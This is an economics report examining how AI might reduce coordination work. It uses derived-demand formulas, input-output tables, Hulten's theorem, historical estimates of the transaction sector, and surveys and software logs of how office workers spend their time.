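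The biggest simplification is the assumption that AI costs nothing. If the AI needed for the original output cost as much as 10 workers, the price would fall by 40 per cent instead of 50, and with an elasticity of 1 the firm would employ 83 people instead of 100. AI may become very cheap, but Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that it will not be free, because computing power spent on one job is not available for another. In his model of an economy where AI can do all work, people who compete with AI eventually earn what it would cost to replace them with computing power.

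Labour is also only one of the firm's costs. If wages were half of the total, the price would fall by only a quarter, and with a demand elasticity of 1 the firm would employ 67 people.

The elasticity can change over time. Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) recounts the economist James Bessen's history of textiles, in which power looms cut the labour needed for each yard of cloth but made cloth so cheap that employment rose for decades. Once people had most of the cloth they wanted, further automation reduced employment. An elasticity estimated in a technology's early years may therefore not hold later.

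### The Hicks-Marshall rules of derived demand

Most office work is a small part of the cost of something else. Suppose that sales reports and similar work make up 2 per cent of the cost of a furniture company's desks. Halving the cost of that work would cut the price of a desk by 1 per cent, and with a price elasticity of demand of 1 the company would sell 1 per cent more desks. If 100 people had done this work and 50 now could, the extra sales would add back half a job.

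Marshall set out rules for derived demand of this kind, and in 1932 the economist John Hicks turned them into a formula. Demand for an input responds more strongly to its price when:

- firms can easily replace it with other inputs;
- customers respond strongly to the price of the final product;
- suppliers of the other inputs can readily provide more of them;
- the input makes up a large share of total costs.

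If firms can buy as much of the other inputs as they like at a constant price, the formula is:

λ = (1 − κ)σ + κη

λ is the percentage by which firms cut their use of the input when its price rises by 1 per cent, and κ is the input's share of total costs. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms shift the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. η is the price elasticity of demand for the product. The term (1 − κ)σ is the substitution effect, in which firms switch to other inputs. The term κη is the scale effect, in which a higher price for the product reduces sales.

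If wages are 80 per cent of costs, σ is 0.5 and η is 1, then λ is 0.9, so a 1 per cent pay rise cuts employment by 0.9 per cent.

When other inputs are harder to get, Hicks's full formula applies:

λ = [σ(η + e) + κe(η − σ)] / [η + e − κ(η − σ)]

Here e is the percentage by which the supply of the other input rises when its price rises by 1 per cent. If e is 1, λ in the example falls from 0.9 to 0.875.

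Two of the rules have exceptions. A larger cost share makes demand more responsive only if η is greater than σ, so Angrist (2017) calls the rule "more like a riddle" than a law in *Notes on Labor Demand*. Chirinko and Mallick (2006) point out in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand* that Hicks treated the cost share as fixed, although it changes with prices unless σ is exactly 1. After correcting for this, they find that easier replacement does not always make demand more responsive.

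These formulas describe a change in wages, whereas AI changes the price of the input that competes with labour. Angrist gives the formula for that case too. When the other input becomes 1 per cent cheaper, employment changes by:

(1 − κ)(η − σ) per cent

When AI gets cheaper, employment rises if customers respond to lower prices (η) more strongly than firms respond to the chance to replace workers (σ). If AI is 20 per cent of costs, σ is 0.5 and η is 1, a 1 per cent fall in the price of AI raises employment by 0.1 per cent. If σ is 2 instead, employment falls by 0.2 per cent. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) reaches the same condition for whole occupations, finding that automation raises demand for them only if customers are sensitive to price and the technology is a poor substitute for the workers.

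Coordination work is an input to the core work it supports, and few other inputs can replace it. A meeting tool that costs $10 a month is a tiny share of the cost of employing the person who uses it, so halving its price would not lead a firm to hire more people. But if the firm halves its staff, the supplier loses half its users at that firm, whatever price it charges.

### Tracing lost users through other industries

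A supplier that loses sales buys less from its own suppliers, so the loss spreads. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output models to trace such effects, and his first tables described the American economy in 1919 and 1929. *Leontief–BLS Partnership* (2001) reports that almost a fifth of gross output in those tables went into a category called "undistributed", because Leontief lacked accounts for wholesale and retail trade, banking, government and some transport. A good deal of office work takes place in those sectors.

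Take an economy with two industries. One sells services to households, and the other makes collaboration software. Each dollar of services needs $0.10 of software, and each dollar of software needs $0.20 of software, because software companies hold meetings too. These two numbers are the coefficients. If x is the total amount of software that the economy must make for each dollar of services, then:

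x = 0.10 + 0.20x, so x = 0.10 / (1 − 0.20) = 0.125

Adding up the rounds of purchases gives the same answer. The services firms buy $0.10 of software, the software firms need another $0.02 of software to make that, then $0.004 to make the $0.02, and so on. For any number of industries, the formula is x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where x is the list of total outputs, A is the table of coefficients, d is the list of final purchases, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

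BEA's *total requirements table* gives such figures for real industries. They measure gross output, so the $0.125 includes software that software firms sell to each other. A later note in BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. I-O Accounts* (2006) explains that the agency stopped calling these figures "multipliers" in 2009 because people could confuse them with estimates of how government spending raises GDP.

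If AI let the services industry deliver the same services with half as many software users, its coefficient would fall from 0.10 to 0.05, and the total requirement would fall to 0.05/0.80, or 0.0625. If households bought $100 million of services, software sales would fall from $12.5 million to $6.25 million. A software industry with one employee for every $250,000 of sales would go from 50 employees to 25, even though AI had not taken over any of their tasks. If software companies also halved their own use of software, the requirement would fall further, to 0.05/0.90, or about 0.056.

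Software sales would also have halved if households had bought half as many services, and the software companies' accounts would look the same. Sales would then recover when household spending did. When the coefficient (the software bought per unit of services) halves instead, households get the same services as before, and services output would have to double for software sales to recover. An analyst who mistook this for a recession would wrongly expect sales to rebound. The services industry also has money left over, which it may spend on AI, pay out as profit or pass on in lower prices.

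Alfred Kähler's 1933 German dissertation treated a new machine as a change in one industry's column of coefficients, and kept this separate from a change in what people consume (Gehrke 1998, *Alfred Kähler's Die Theorie der Arbeiterfreisetzung durch die Maschine*). It made this distinction before Leontief published his first American tables. In Kähler's example, a new way of building machines cuts labour from four parts in ten of the industry's costs to two parts in twelve, and the industry uses more coal, iron and machinery instead. The displaced workers find jobs again only after firms have invested the extra profits in new capital. AI would change the services industry's column in a similar way, with less labour, less collaboration software and a new entry for computing.

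### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that the economy-wide gain from higher productivity in one industry is, to a first approximation, the industry's productivity gain multiplied by its sales as a share of GDP. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for a fifth of spending becomes 10 per cent less productive, and total output falls by 2 per cent.

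In the two-industry economy, software sales are 12.5 per cent of GDP, so making software production 10 per cent more efficient adds about 1.25 per cent to GDP. The share is 12.5 per cent rather than 10 because software firms also benefit from cheaper software.

If AI has already halved the number of software users, software sales are only 6.25 per cent of GDP, and the same improvement is worth about 0.6 per cent. A forecaster who estimates the benefit of better meeting software from today's spending, then adds the benefit of needing fewer meetings, will count part of the gain twice.

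Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, explain why Hulten's rule is inaccurate for large changes. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4 per cent of American GDP, so under the rule a large failure in either would do the same damage. But losing electricity would do more damage, because factories cannot run without power, while shoppers can go to other shops. When electricity is scarce, its share of spending rises, and so does the damage from losing more of it. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, Hulten's rule gives a loss of 0.23 per cent of world output, and allowing for the rise in oil's share raises it to 0.61 per cent.

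Extrapolating from an activity's current share of GDP overstates the gain from large improvements in it if the rest of the economy has only limited use for more of it. As the activity becomes cheaper, its share shrinks and each further improvement adds less to GDP. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) gives an example from the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, and if the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else is one half, infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent.

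Forecasts of the gains from AI can depend heavily on how easily the work it speeds up can replace other work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) forecasts a gain of about 20 per cent over ten years by multiplying the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9 per cent) by the productivity gain on those tasks (175.1 per cent) and by labour's share of costs (57 per cent). That multiplication would be exact only if the work that AI speeds up could perfectly replace all other work. If the economy always spent the same share of its income on that work, the same inputs would give about 12 per cent. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, they would give about 8 per cent, and even an unlimited productivity gain on those tasks would add no more than about 13 per cent.

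Hulten's theorem also cannot be used to predict unemployment. In Baqaee and Farhi's version, the supply of each kind of labour is fixed and wages adjust until everyone has work. Workers who leave the software industry therefore always produce something else, and the gain includes what they produce.

### What fixed coefficients leave out

In an input-output table with fixed coefficients, each industry's needs grow in proportion to its output. Kähler assumed that the mix of inputs in coal mining stays the same however much coal the mines produce, and Leontief's model has the same property. But if coordination depends on the number of pairs of people or the number of projects, a services industry that doubles in size will not need exactly twice as much coordination.

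The model also leaves out the effects of prices. Its firms do not switch to cheaper inputs, and its customers do not buy more when a product gets cheaper. An analyst can change a coefficient by hand, as in the software example, but cannot use the model to decide what the new number should be.

In the 1980s, Leontief and Faye Duchin projected the effect of computers on American jobs. They assumed that word processors would cut typing time by 80 per cent and create no lasting extra work. Their model projected that the number of clerical workers would fall slightly between 1982 and 1995, from 18.0 million to 17.8 million, while total employment grew by a third. But between 1960 and 1980, American clerical employment had risen from about 10 million to more than 18 million, partly because computers made it affordable to prepare reports that managers had previously done without. The model also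 projected a 46 per cent rise in the number of farm workers, which nobody expected and which came entirely from the assumption that only computers would raise productivity.

Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, used four decades of data from several countries to estimate the responses that models with fixed coefficients omit. An industry that automates may sell more, its customers may expand because their inputs are cheaper, spending may move to other industries, and higher incomes may raise demand everywhere. The study found that automation reduced employment in the industries that adopted it, but that job gains in customer industries and from higher overall demand made up for the losses. Its data predate the current generation of AI. They also cover whole industries, so they do not show whether the new jobs involved as much coordination as the old ones.

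An input-output table records only what firms buy from each other. A subscription to a meeting tool appears as a purchase, but the hours a firm's staff spend in meetings are included in its wage bill with all their other work.

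## What national accounts say about the size of coordination

A company's accounts show what it pays its staff, but not how much of that pay goes on keeping colleagues informed. Wallis and North (1986), in *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970*, addressed this by sorting workers by occupation. They added up the industries that mainly arrange exchanges and the pay of people who do similar work in other firms. The total, which they called the transaction sector, was about half of the American economy by 1970.

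### What Wallis and North counted

Wallis and North define transaction costs using the sale of a house. The buyer's costs are everything she spends that the seller does not receive, including her lawyer's fee and the weekends she spends looking at other houses. The seller's are the costs he would avoid if he sold the house to himself, such as the agent's commission. This is close to the one-person test, but it applies to the whole economy instead of one office process. Official statistics record the payments to the lawyer and the agent but not the buyer's weekends, so Wallis and North measured only paid services.

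Wallis and North applied the same idea inside firms. In their illustration, Henry Ford buys cars from his managers, who buy work from supervisors, who buy it from the people on the assembly line. Everybody between Ford and the line spends the day arranging and checking those deals. Classifying each employee would have meant studying every industry in detail, so they classified whole occupations instead.

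In finance, insurance, real estate, and wholesale and retail trade, they counted everything the industry used, including buildings and equipment. In all other private industries they counted only the wages of managers, foremen, clerks, sales staff, accountants, lawyers, inspectors and guards. They counted 30 per cent of an industry's wage bill if those occupations made up 30 per cent of its workers. This treats a manager as earning her industry's average wage, and it leaves out equipment such as her desk and telephone.

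They made a high and a low estimate for government. The high estimate includes all spending on defence, police, the post and general administration, plus the pay of managers and clerks in other public programmes. The low estimate includes only the pay of managers and clerks across government and the pay of the armed forces.

| Percentage of gross national product | 1870 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale and retail trade | 16.1 | 18.2 |
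| Finance, insurance and real estate | 4.2 | 12.2 |
| Managers, clerks and similar staff in other private firms | 2.2 | 10.4 |
| Government, low estimate | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| Government, high estimate | 3.6 | 13.9 |
| **Total, low estimate** | **24.2** | **46.7** |
| **Total, high estimate** | **26.1** | **54.7** |

These figures come from the chapter's tables. Its text gives 1.4 per cent for staff in other private firms in 1870 and 18 per cent for the whole private sector, but the tables imply 2.2 and 22.5. Wallis and North used the table figures again in 1988.

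The low estimate rose by 22.5 percentage points, and trade accounts for only about 2 of them. Finance, insurance and real estate added 8, staff inside other firms another 8, and government 4, so most of the growth came from offices. The number of clerical workers rose from 877,000 in 1900 to 14.2 million in 1970, while the labour force nearly tripled.

The 10.4 per cent for staff in other firms is the closest of these figures to coordination work as this report defines it, but it is not an exact match. It includes all of a manager's pay, even for hours spent on decisions that one person working alone would still have to make, and leaves out engineers' pay, although an engineer may spend half the week in meetings.

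### Doubtful classifications

The most important choice is how to count trade. Wallis and North reasoned that delivering a couch changes the product, because a couch in the living room is a different good from a couch in the shop, so they left the transport industry out of their count. Shops and wholesalers also move and store goods, but Wallis and North judged that part of their work small and counted both industries in full.

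Counting trade is reasonable in a study of the costs of exchange, but a study of white-collar work should exclude most of it, because a shop assistant's job depends on customers, not colleagues. Removing trade reduces the low estimate for 1970 from 47 per cent to 28 per cent. It also leaves only 8 per cent for 1870, so the rise looks steeper.

Police and guards were harder for them to classify. They imagine someone on a desert island who fits a lock to keep out a clever monkey. No exchange has taken place, so the lock should not be a transaction cost, but a lock on a door in Manhattan seems to be one. "Frankly we do not know the answer," they wrote, and they included police and guards in their total. This barely affects the total, since these jobs were about 1 per cent of the workforce in 1970.

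Military spending, including foreign relations and veterans' benefits, was about 9 per cent of national product in 1970 and explains most of the gap between the high and low estimates. In a critical comment in the same volume, the economist Lance Davis pointed out that government spending counted as pure transaction services would fall from 11.3 to 8.5 per cent of national product if the series were extended to 1980. Foreign policy can change military spending without changing how much coordination an economy needs, so the low estimate is the better one here.

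Davis mainly objected that small changes to the list of occupations could reverse the trend. On Wallis and North's list, transaction workers rose from 15 per cent of the workforce in 1900 to 38 per cent in 1970. Davis added farmers, who manage their own businesses, and removed clerks, some of whose work arguably improves the product. With those changes, the share fell from 32 per cent to 22 per cent over the same period.

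That result requires both changes. If only the clerks are removed, the share still rises from 12 to 20 per cent, and if only the farmers are added, it still rises from 35 to 40 per cent. Counting farmers also makes little sense if the question is how much work comes from dividing tasks among people, since a farmer who does everything herself has nobody to coordinate with. Davis showed that the size of the increase depends heavily on definitions, but he gave no good reason to think that coordination in offices shrank.

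His criticism of using occupations at all was stronger, because a census records only one job per person. A farmer who spends a third of her time managing counts as a farmer, but if the farm grows and employs one manager and two field hands, the census records a manager. Wallis and North give a similar example of a man who works half his time as a foreman and half as a carpenter, then becomes a full-time foreman when the firm doubles in size. The recorded share of foremen rises from zero to 5 per cent, although supervision is the same share of the firm's work as before.

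Conversely, AI could make coordination appear to shrink more than it does. If a company dismisses its two schedulers, and a hundred other employees then each spend a few minutes a day arranging meetings with an AI tool, the coordination jobs disappear from the statistics but some of the work continues.

Some costs do not fit either category. In *The measurement of transaction costs in Poland, 1996-2014*, Graca-Gelert and Sulejewicz (2021) describe a factory that loses output because a plan arrived late. The cause could be slow planning, which is a coordination cost, or machinery that cannot adapt to a late change, which is a production cost. Graca-Gelert and Sulejewicz followed the American method closely and got results similar to those of other studies, but the ambiguities left them sceptical of the whole approach.

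### Estimates for other countries

Several economists have repeated the exercise for other countries. Wang's *Measuring Transaction Costs* (2003) reports results for Australia and Argentina, and Chobanov and Egbert's *The Rise of the Transaction Sector in the Bulgarian Economy* (2007) reports results for Bulgaria.

| Country | First estimate | Last estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 32 per cent (1911) | 60 per cent (1991) |
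| Argentina | 25 per cent (1930) | 35 per cent (1990) |
| Bulgaria | 37 per cent (1997) | 52 per cent (2003) |

The direction is the same everywhere, but the levels are hard to compare because researchers had to adapt the categories to each country's statistics. Bulgaria's 15-point rise in six years is too fast to reflect a change in how offices work. Chobanov, Egbert and Giuredzheklieva (2007), in *The Transaction Sector in the Bulgarian Economy*, treat it as a sign that market institutions were developing after communism. They also note that the unrecorded economy was more than 32 per cent of Bulgarian output in the mid-1990s. When a trader who used to deal in cash starts keeping books, the measured transaction sector can grow even if she trades no more than before.

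The Dutch study *Greasing the Wheels of Trade* counted workers rather than output and found about 25 per cent of them in transaction jobs, or 29 per cent with transport and distribution included. Both shares are well below the American figure of 38 per cent for 1970, which again shows how much the estimate depends on which occupations are counted.

### Managers and clerks in 2025

The newest American figures can be roughly compared with those for the last year Wallis and North studied. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026), office and administrative support made up 11.4 per cent of jobs, management 7.2 per cent, and business and financial operations 6.8 per cent, or about a quarter in total.

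Those figures come from a survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed. In its survey of households, which includes them, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 31.0 million people in management, business and financial occupations in 2025 and 16.4 million in office support. Together they made up 29 per cent of the 163.5 million people in work. The household survey is closer to the census that Wallis and North used, and its count of sales workers can also be compared with theirs.

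| Percentage of people in work | 1970 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical and office support | 18 | 10 |
| Managers, accountants, personnel and similar staff | 9 | 19 |
| Sales | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 34 | 38 |

The 1970 and 2025 categories do not match exactly. The 2025 group in the middle row includes financial and business specialists whom the 1970 figure leaves out, and 875,000 people in agriculture, most of them probably farmers. Some of the change may also come from new job titles, for example if a company now calls its bookkeeper a financial analyst.

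The clerical share almost halved as computers took over most typing, filing and bookkeeping, but the white-collar total did not fall. Someone in 1970 who correctly predicted the loss of clerical jobs and subtracted them from the total would have badly underestimated it. The figures cannot show whether the extra managers and specialists do coordination work or core work, since a financial analyst may spend her day on either.

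### Why the share can rise when exchange gets cheaper

Companies try to keep transaction costs down, and railways, telephones and typewriters helped them do so. Yet the share of the economy devoted to exchange roughly doubled in a century. Wang thinks this mismatch gives reason to question whether the size of the transaction sector measures transaction costs at all.

The usual explanation is that the sector's size depends on both the number of exchanges and the cost of each. Suppose an economy produces $10,000 of goods and makes 100 sales, and arranging a sale costs $10. Exchange then takes up 10 per cent of output. If the cost falls to $5, producers can specialise more and sell more to each other. If they then make 300 sales and output rises to $12,000, exchange costs $1,500, or 12.5 per cent of output, although each sale costs half as much to arrange. If exchange were so expensive that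 nobody traded, the share would be zero.

Argentina's transaction sector was much smaller than Australia's around 1990, even though exchange there was expensive. Wang cites research from the 1990s which found that getting a telephone installed within two weeks cost $6,000 in Argentina and $130 in Malaysia. Such high costs keep people from trading, which keeps the measured sector small.

In another example from Davis, a firm must make two widgets for every one it sells because it has to hold stock. If a widget costs $1 to make, each sale costs $2. A middleman who holds stock for many firms charges 50 cents per sale, so the firm makes only one widget and the total falls to $1.50. Transaction costs have risen from zero to a third of the total, and everybody is better off. Davis concluded that only total cost matters and that dividing it into two kinds achieves little. The division does matter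 for forecasting jobs, because widget makers and middlemen employ different people.

Neither example proves that the cost per exchange fell in the United States between 1870 and 1970. Wallis and North did not count exchanges, and they wrote that total transaction costs might or might not have risen. One of their explanations for the sector's growth suggests that exchange became more expensive, because people who had bought from neighbours began buying from strangers, which required more detailed contracts, more inspection and more enforcement. They also thought that larger factories needed more staff to keep materials coming in and goods going out, and that new government agencies imposed costs on everyone else.

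Davis's comment also recalls Seymour Melman's 1956 finding that administrative staff had grown relative to production workers in both British and American industry. Melman thought productivity had risen slowly in administration. If so, coordination's share of jobs may have grown simply because productivity rose faster in production. The same could happen in the firm of 100 workers. If its 40 coordination jobs depend on the number of projects, and AI halves its core work, coordination rises from 40 to 57 per cent of jobs even though the amount of coordination stays the same.

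These two explanations lead to opposite predictions about AI. If the sector grew because exchange became cheaper, then cheaper coordination may lead companies to want much more of it. If the sector grew because coordination was hard to make cheaper, then AI that does it well removes the reason for the growth, and the sector's share should fall. National accounts are consistent with both explanations, and both probably contributed. The sector's growth in the century from 1870 is therefore weaker evidence for a rebound than it first appears.

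Even if cheaper exchange was the main cause, the analogy may not hold for jobs. A firm that made three times as many deals in 1920 had to hire more clerks, whereas an AI system can send three times as many purchase orders without any more clerks. In the example above, spending on exchange rises from $1,000 to $1,500, but if people do only a fifth of the work, the wages paid for it fall to $300.

Railways and telephones made it easier to divide work among distant specialists, but AI can also remove handovers by doing several specialists' work itself. Those earlier technologies are therefore a better guide to AI's effect on trade between firms, which will still have different owners and interests, than to its effect on a single office process.

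### Office services that businesses sell to each other

Simon Kuznets, who developed much of the American system of national income statistics, worried in the 1940s that national accounts made rich countries look richer than they were by counting some of the costs of running a complicated economy as benefits. His examples included commuting, fees to employment agencies and almost all business services. After 1986, critics suggested that Wallis and North should correct for this by subtracting the transaction sector from national product.

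In reply, Wallis and North (1988) found in *Should Transaction Costs be Subtracted from Gross National Product?* that the accounts already treat almost all transaction costs correctly, because national product adds up only final purchases. When the furniture company hires an accountancy firm, the price of its desks has to cover the fee, and the accounts do not add it again. The same is true of the wages of the company's own clerks. Kuznets's objection could apply only to transaction services that final users buy.

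In the 1972 input-output tables, about 40 per cent of the output of trade, finance, insurance and real estate, excluding housing, went to other businesses as intermediate inputs. Removing the other 60 per cent from national product lowers annual growth between 1870 and 1970 from 3.50 to 3.43 per cent. Removing the entire transaction sector would have lowered it to 3.18 per cent. Wallis and North had to assume that the 40 per cent share also applied in 1870. They acknowledged that this was a problem, but said that a share of 20 or 60 per cent would have led to the same conclusion.

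The 40 per cent is a poor guide to office services today, because shops and banks have millions of households as customers. Households seldom buy professional and business services such as auditing, consulting, payroll and recruitment, so the intermediate share there is almost certainly higher. Information services are more mixed, selling films to households and databases to companies. Professional and business services matter far more for jobs, with 22.1 million American employees in 2025 compared with 2.8 million in information. The intermediate share also understates how much businesses buy, because the accounts classify long-lived purchases such as software as investment.

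A high intermediate share means that an industry sells much of its output to other businesses. The work may or may not be overhead, as the following examples show.

| | Businesses buy it to make something else | Final users buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly core work | Steel for desks, engineering drawings | A haircut, a desk for the home |
| Mostly coordination work | Recruiting staff, software for booking meetings | The service a family gets from an estate agent |

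Steel and meeting software are both intermediate inputs, but steel isn't considered overhead. If a furniture company made the same number of desks with half the office staff, it would need as much steel and as many engineering drawings as before, but less recruiting and meeting software. An input-output table puts all four purchases in the same column, and a forecaster who applied one percentage cut to the whole column would be wrong about each of them.

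A growing market for business services does not mean that companies do more coordination. If a furniture company stops writing its monthly report on competitors' prices and pays an agency $1,000 to do it, that amount moves from its wage bill to its purchases of intermediate inputs, but the amount of research stays the same. Wallis and North's measure has a similar weakness. If a manufacturer closes its sales department and sells through a wholesaler, the transaction sector grows to include the wholesaler's warehouses and lorries as well as its clerks.

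## What diaries, surveys and software logs say about working time

Researchers measure how much of the working week goes on coordination by asking people how they spend their time or by recording it with software. Their estimates range from about an eighth of working time to three-fifths, mainly because they counted different things and studied different people.

### What Microsoft's logs count

The most familiar figure comes from logs of office software. In Microsoft's *Will AI Fix Work?* (2023), the average employee spends 57 per cent of logged time communicating and 43 per cent creating. Teams meetings take 23 per cent, chat 19 and email 15, while Excel takes 18, Word 10, PowerPoint 8 and OneNote 7. Microsoft counted deliberate actions by its business customers, such as attending a meeting or editing a document, on weekdays over 28 days ending in March 2023.

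The 57 per cent is a share of the time people spend in these programs, though people often quote it as a share of the working week. If the analyst at the furniture company works 40 hours and spends 20 of them in Microsoft's programs, 57 per cent of those 20 hours is 11.4 hours, or a little over a quarter of her week.

The logs would miss the hours she spends in the orders database, which are core work, and her phone calls and corridor conversations, which are mostly coordination. They would count her six-page report and slides as "creating", although someone doing the whole job alone would need only a page of notes. They would count an email to a customer as "communicating", although customers would still write to her if she had no colleagues.

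Software logs can miss a large part of the working day. Meyer, Fritz and colleagues (2018) monitored the computers of 20 software developers in four companies. On an average day, they worked 8.4 hours and were active at the computer for 4.3 of them.

The quarter of Microsoft's users with the most meetings spent 7.5 hours a week in them, so the average user spent at most that. If meetings took 7.5 hours and made up 23 per cent of the time in these programs, the total would be about 33 hours, and the 57 per cent spent communicating would be about 19. The average user therefore communicated through these programs for less than half of a 40-hour week, and probably a good deal less. That average includes frontline workers, and Microsoft notes that email and meetings take a larger share of the week for people who work mainly with information.

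Others have misreported these figures. *Microsoft Study* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the most active 25 per cent of users spent 8.8 hours a week on email and 7.5 in meetings, about two working days in total. Microsoft's figures describe the heaviest email users and the heaviest meeting users separately, and these may not be the same people. The meeting-statistics website recurring.fyi cites the same research for a figure of 16 hours a week in Teams meetings alone, which is probably the sum of the email and meeting hours.

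In 2025 Microsoft reported that the average worker received 117 emails and 153 Teams messages a day. The data ran to February 2025 and left out schools and customers in the European Union. Converting these counts into hours is hard because the result depends on the time assumed per message. At 30 seconds per email and 10 seconds per chat message, they would take 84 minutes, or 18 per cent of an eight-hour day. At a minute per email and 30 seconds per chat message, they would take 40 per cent.

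Microsoft also wrote that employees are interrupted every two minutes, but according to its method note, this applies only to the fifth of users who receive the most messages and meeting invitations, about 275 a day. The two averages for emails and chat messages add up to 270. A typical user could hardly receive almost as many as the heaviest fifth, so the "average worker" must be a heavy user too.

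Microsoft's *Agents, human agency, and the opportunity for every organization* (2026) sorts about 105,000 conversations with Copilot, its AI assistant, by purpose. About 19 per cent concerned working with other people, and 49 per cent concerned analysis, problem-solving and similar thinking. These shares cover only what people ask an assistant to do, so they don't measure how people divide their working week.

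### Surveys by companies that sell coordination software

Asana, which sells project-management software, published a survey of 10,223 office workers in 2019. They reported spending 60 per cent of the day on what Asana calls "work about work". According to New Business, this included communicating about project status, searching for information and managing shifting priorities. In another survey for Asana, of 9,615 people in six countries in November 2022, the figure was 58 per cent. Research firms ran both surveys, but Asana helped to write the questions.

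Asana's category is wider than coordination. Somebody working alone would still have to look things up and change her plans, though less often. The Interview Guys' *The Coordination Tax*, a post on a careers blog, repeats Asana's figures of 352 hours a year spent talking about work, 209 duplicating work and 103 in unnecessary meetings. These total 664 hours, about a third of a 2,080-hour working year. The rest of the 60 per cent must come from activities such as searching and replanning, which depend less on work being divided among people.

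Atlassian, another maker of software for teams, found a much smaller number when it surveyed 12,035 knowledge workers in January and February 2026. According to *The AI efficiency paradox*, teams that say AI makes them faster still lose about six hours a person each week to unclear goals, duplicated work and shifting priorities, which is 15 per cent of a 40-hour week. The figure includes only time that people regarded as lost, so it leaves out coordination that they found useful, such as a good meeting.

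### Where "21 per cent that is really 41" comes from

In 2026 a claim spread that managers think coordination takes 21 per cent of their week when it really takes 41. The Interview Guys wrote that the higher number came from managers' "own itemized time logs", which would make it a measurement. They had taken the study from the trade press, where Bacudo's *AI users spend more time on coordination, study finds* (2026) called the same data "itemised responses". Both descriptions go back to a press release from In Parallel, a Helsinki company that sells software for sharing context between people and AI tools. Allwork.Space's *Managers Using AI Daily Report The Highest Coordination Burden, New Study Finds* (2026) reproduces the release.

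In Parallel surveyed 247 managers in five countries, who estimated that coordination took about 21 per cent of their week. But their separate estimates for status meetings, explaining the same context again and searching for information added up to 16.5 hours, or 41 per cent of a 40-hour week. Both figures are self-reported rather than taken from logs.

The itemised total may be closer to the truth, since people forget small tasks when they estimate a whole week. But it can also be too high, because a manager who spends an hour of a status meeting explaining an old decision may report that hour under two headings. If she works 50 hours a week, 16.5 hours is a third of her time, not 41 per cent. The release supports the modest conclusion that managers' answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

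The best-known comparison in the release is even weaker. Managers who used AI every day reported 20.3 hours of coordination a week, while those who never used it reported 9.1. But 86 per cent of the sample used AI, so only about 35 managers had never used it, and managers with full calendars may have been more likely to try it.

### How developers and managers divide their week

Software developers provide a useful check on these surveys because academic researchers have studied their time repeatedly. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft developers in India and the United States how many hours they spent on each of 16 activities during the past five working days. They reported spending about 12 per cent of the week on communication and meetings, 11 per cent on coding, 9 per cent on debugging, 6 per cent on design and 5 per cent on reviewing colleagues' code.

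These shares are almost certainly medians, because the five largest add up to only 43 per cent and the eleven other activities, at under 5 per cent each, could not make up the rest. Some developers reported far more meeting time than others, so the average for communication is probably higher than 12 per cent. Only 484 of the 6,000 invited developers completed the survey, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive at the time.

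The nearest thing to a diary is *Today was a Good Day*, for which Meyer, Barr and colleagues collected 5,971 reports from Microsoft developers. According to DX, a newsletter on developer productivity, the developers described their previous working day, which relies less on memory than describing a typical week. Thomas Zimmermann, one of the researchers, said in a 2019 Microsoft Research podcast that developers spend roughly half the day on development and half on other things, such as meetings and email. They spent 96 minutes writing code on a good day and 66 on a bad one.

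In the monitoring study of 20 developers, about a quarter of working time went to coding and another quarter to collaboration, including email and instant messages. *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020) covers a whole company, whose staff reported an average of 16 hours 36 minutes a week in meetings, including unscheduled meetings and ad hoc conversations. These unscheduled exchanges took more time than scheduled meetings in every role except management, so a study based on calendars would miss more than half of the meeting time for most of the staff. Developers and testers spent about two hours a day in scheduled and unscheduled meetings combined.

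Daily meeting time at the company ranged from 2.1 hours in China to 4 in the United States. People in distributed teams spent 3.6 hours a day in meetings, compared with 3.0 for those who shared an office. Part of this variation reflects who answered. In Poland, for instance, most respondents were developers and few were managers.

Studies consistently find that managers have more meetings than non-managers. Clockwise, which sells calendar software, reports in *The Software Engineering Meeting Benchmark Report* that engineering managers spend seven more hours a week in meetings than software engineers. According to recurring.fyi's summary of a 2017 Harvard Business Review article by Perlow, Hadley and Eun, 182 senior managers averaged 23 hours a week in meetings, compared with about 10 in the 1960s.

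### Why the figures are so far apart

The table converts each figure into a share of a 40-hour week. For senior managers, who often work longer, this overstates the share.

| Whose time | How researchers measured it | Source | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft developers | Survey; meetings and communication | Kumar and colleagues | 12% |
| Knowledge workers in teams that AI has made faster | Vendor's survey; time lost to poor coordination | Atlassian | 15% |
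| Developers in four companies | Monitoring software; all collaboration | Meyer and colleagues | About 25% |
| Developers and testers in a global firm | Survey; all meetings | *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* | About 25% |
| Managers in five countries | Vendor's survey; meetings, re-explaining, searching | Allwork.Space | 41% |
| All staff in a global software firm | Survey; all meetings | *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* | 42% |
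| Business users of Microsoft's programs | Logs; meetings, chat, email | Microsoft | Under 47% |
| Senior managers | Survey; meetings only | recurring.fyi | 58% |
| Office workers | Vendor's survey; "work about work" | Asana | 58–60% |

Microsoft published both the well-known 57 per cent figure and the lowest figure in the table, which shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Developers do most of their core work in programs that the office logs don't cover, so communication could account for nearly all of a developer's time in Teams and Outlook but only a quarter of her week.

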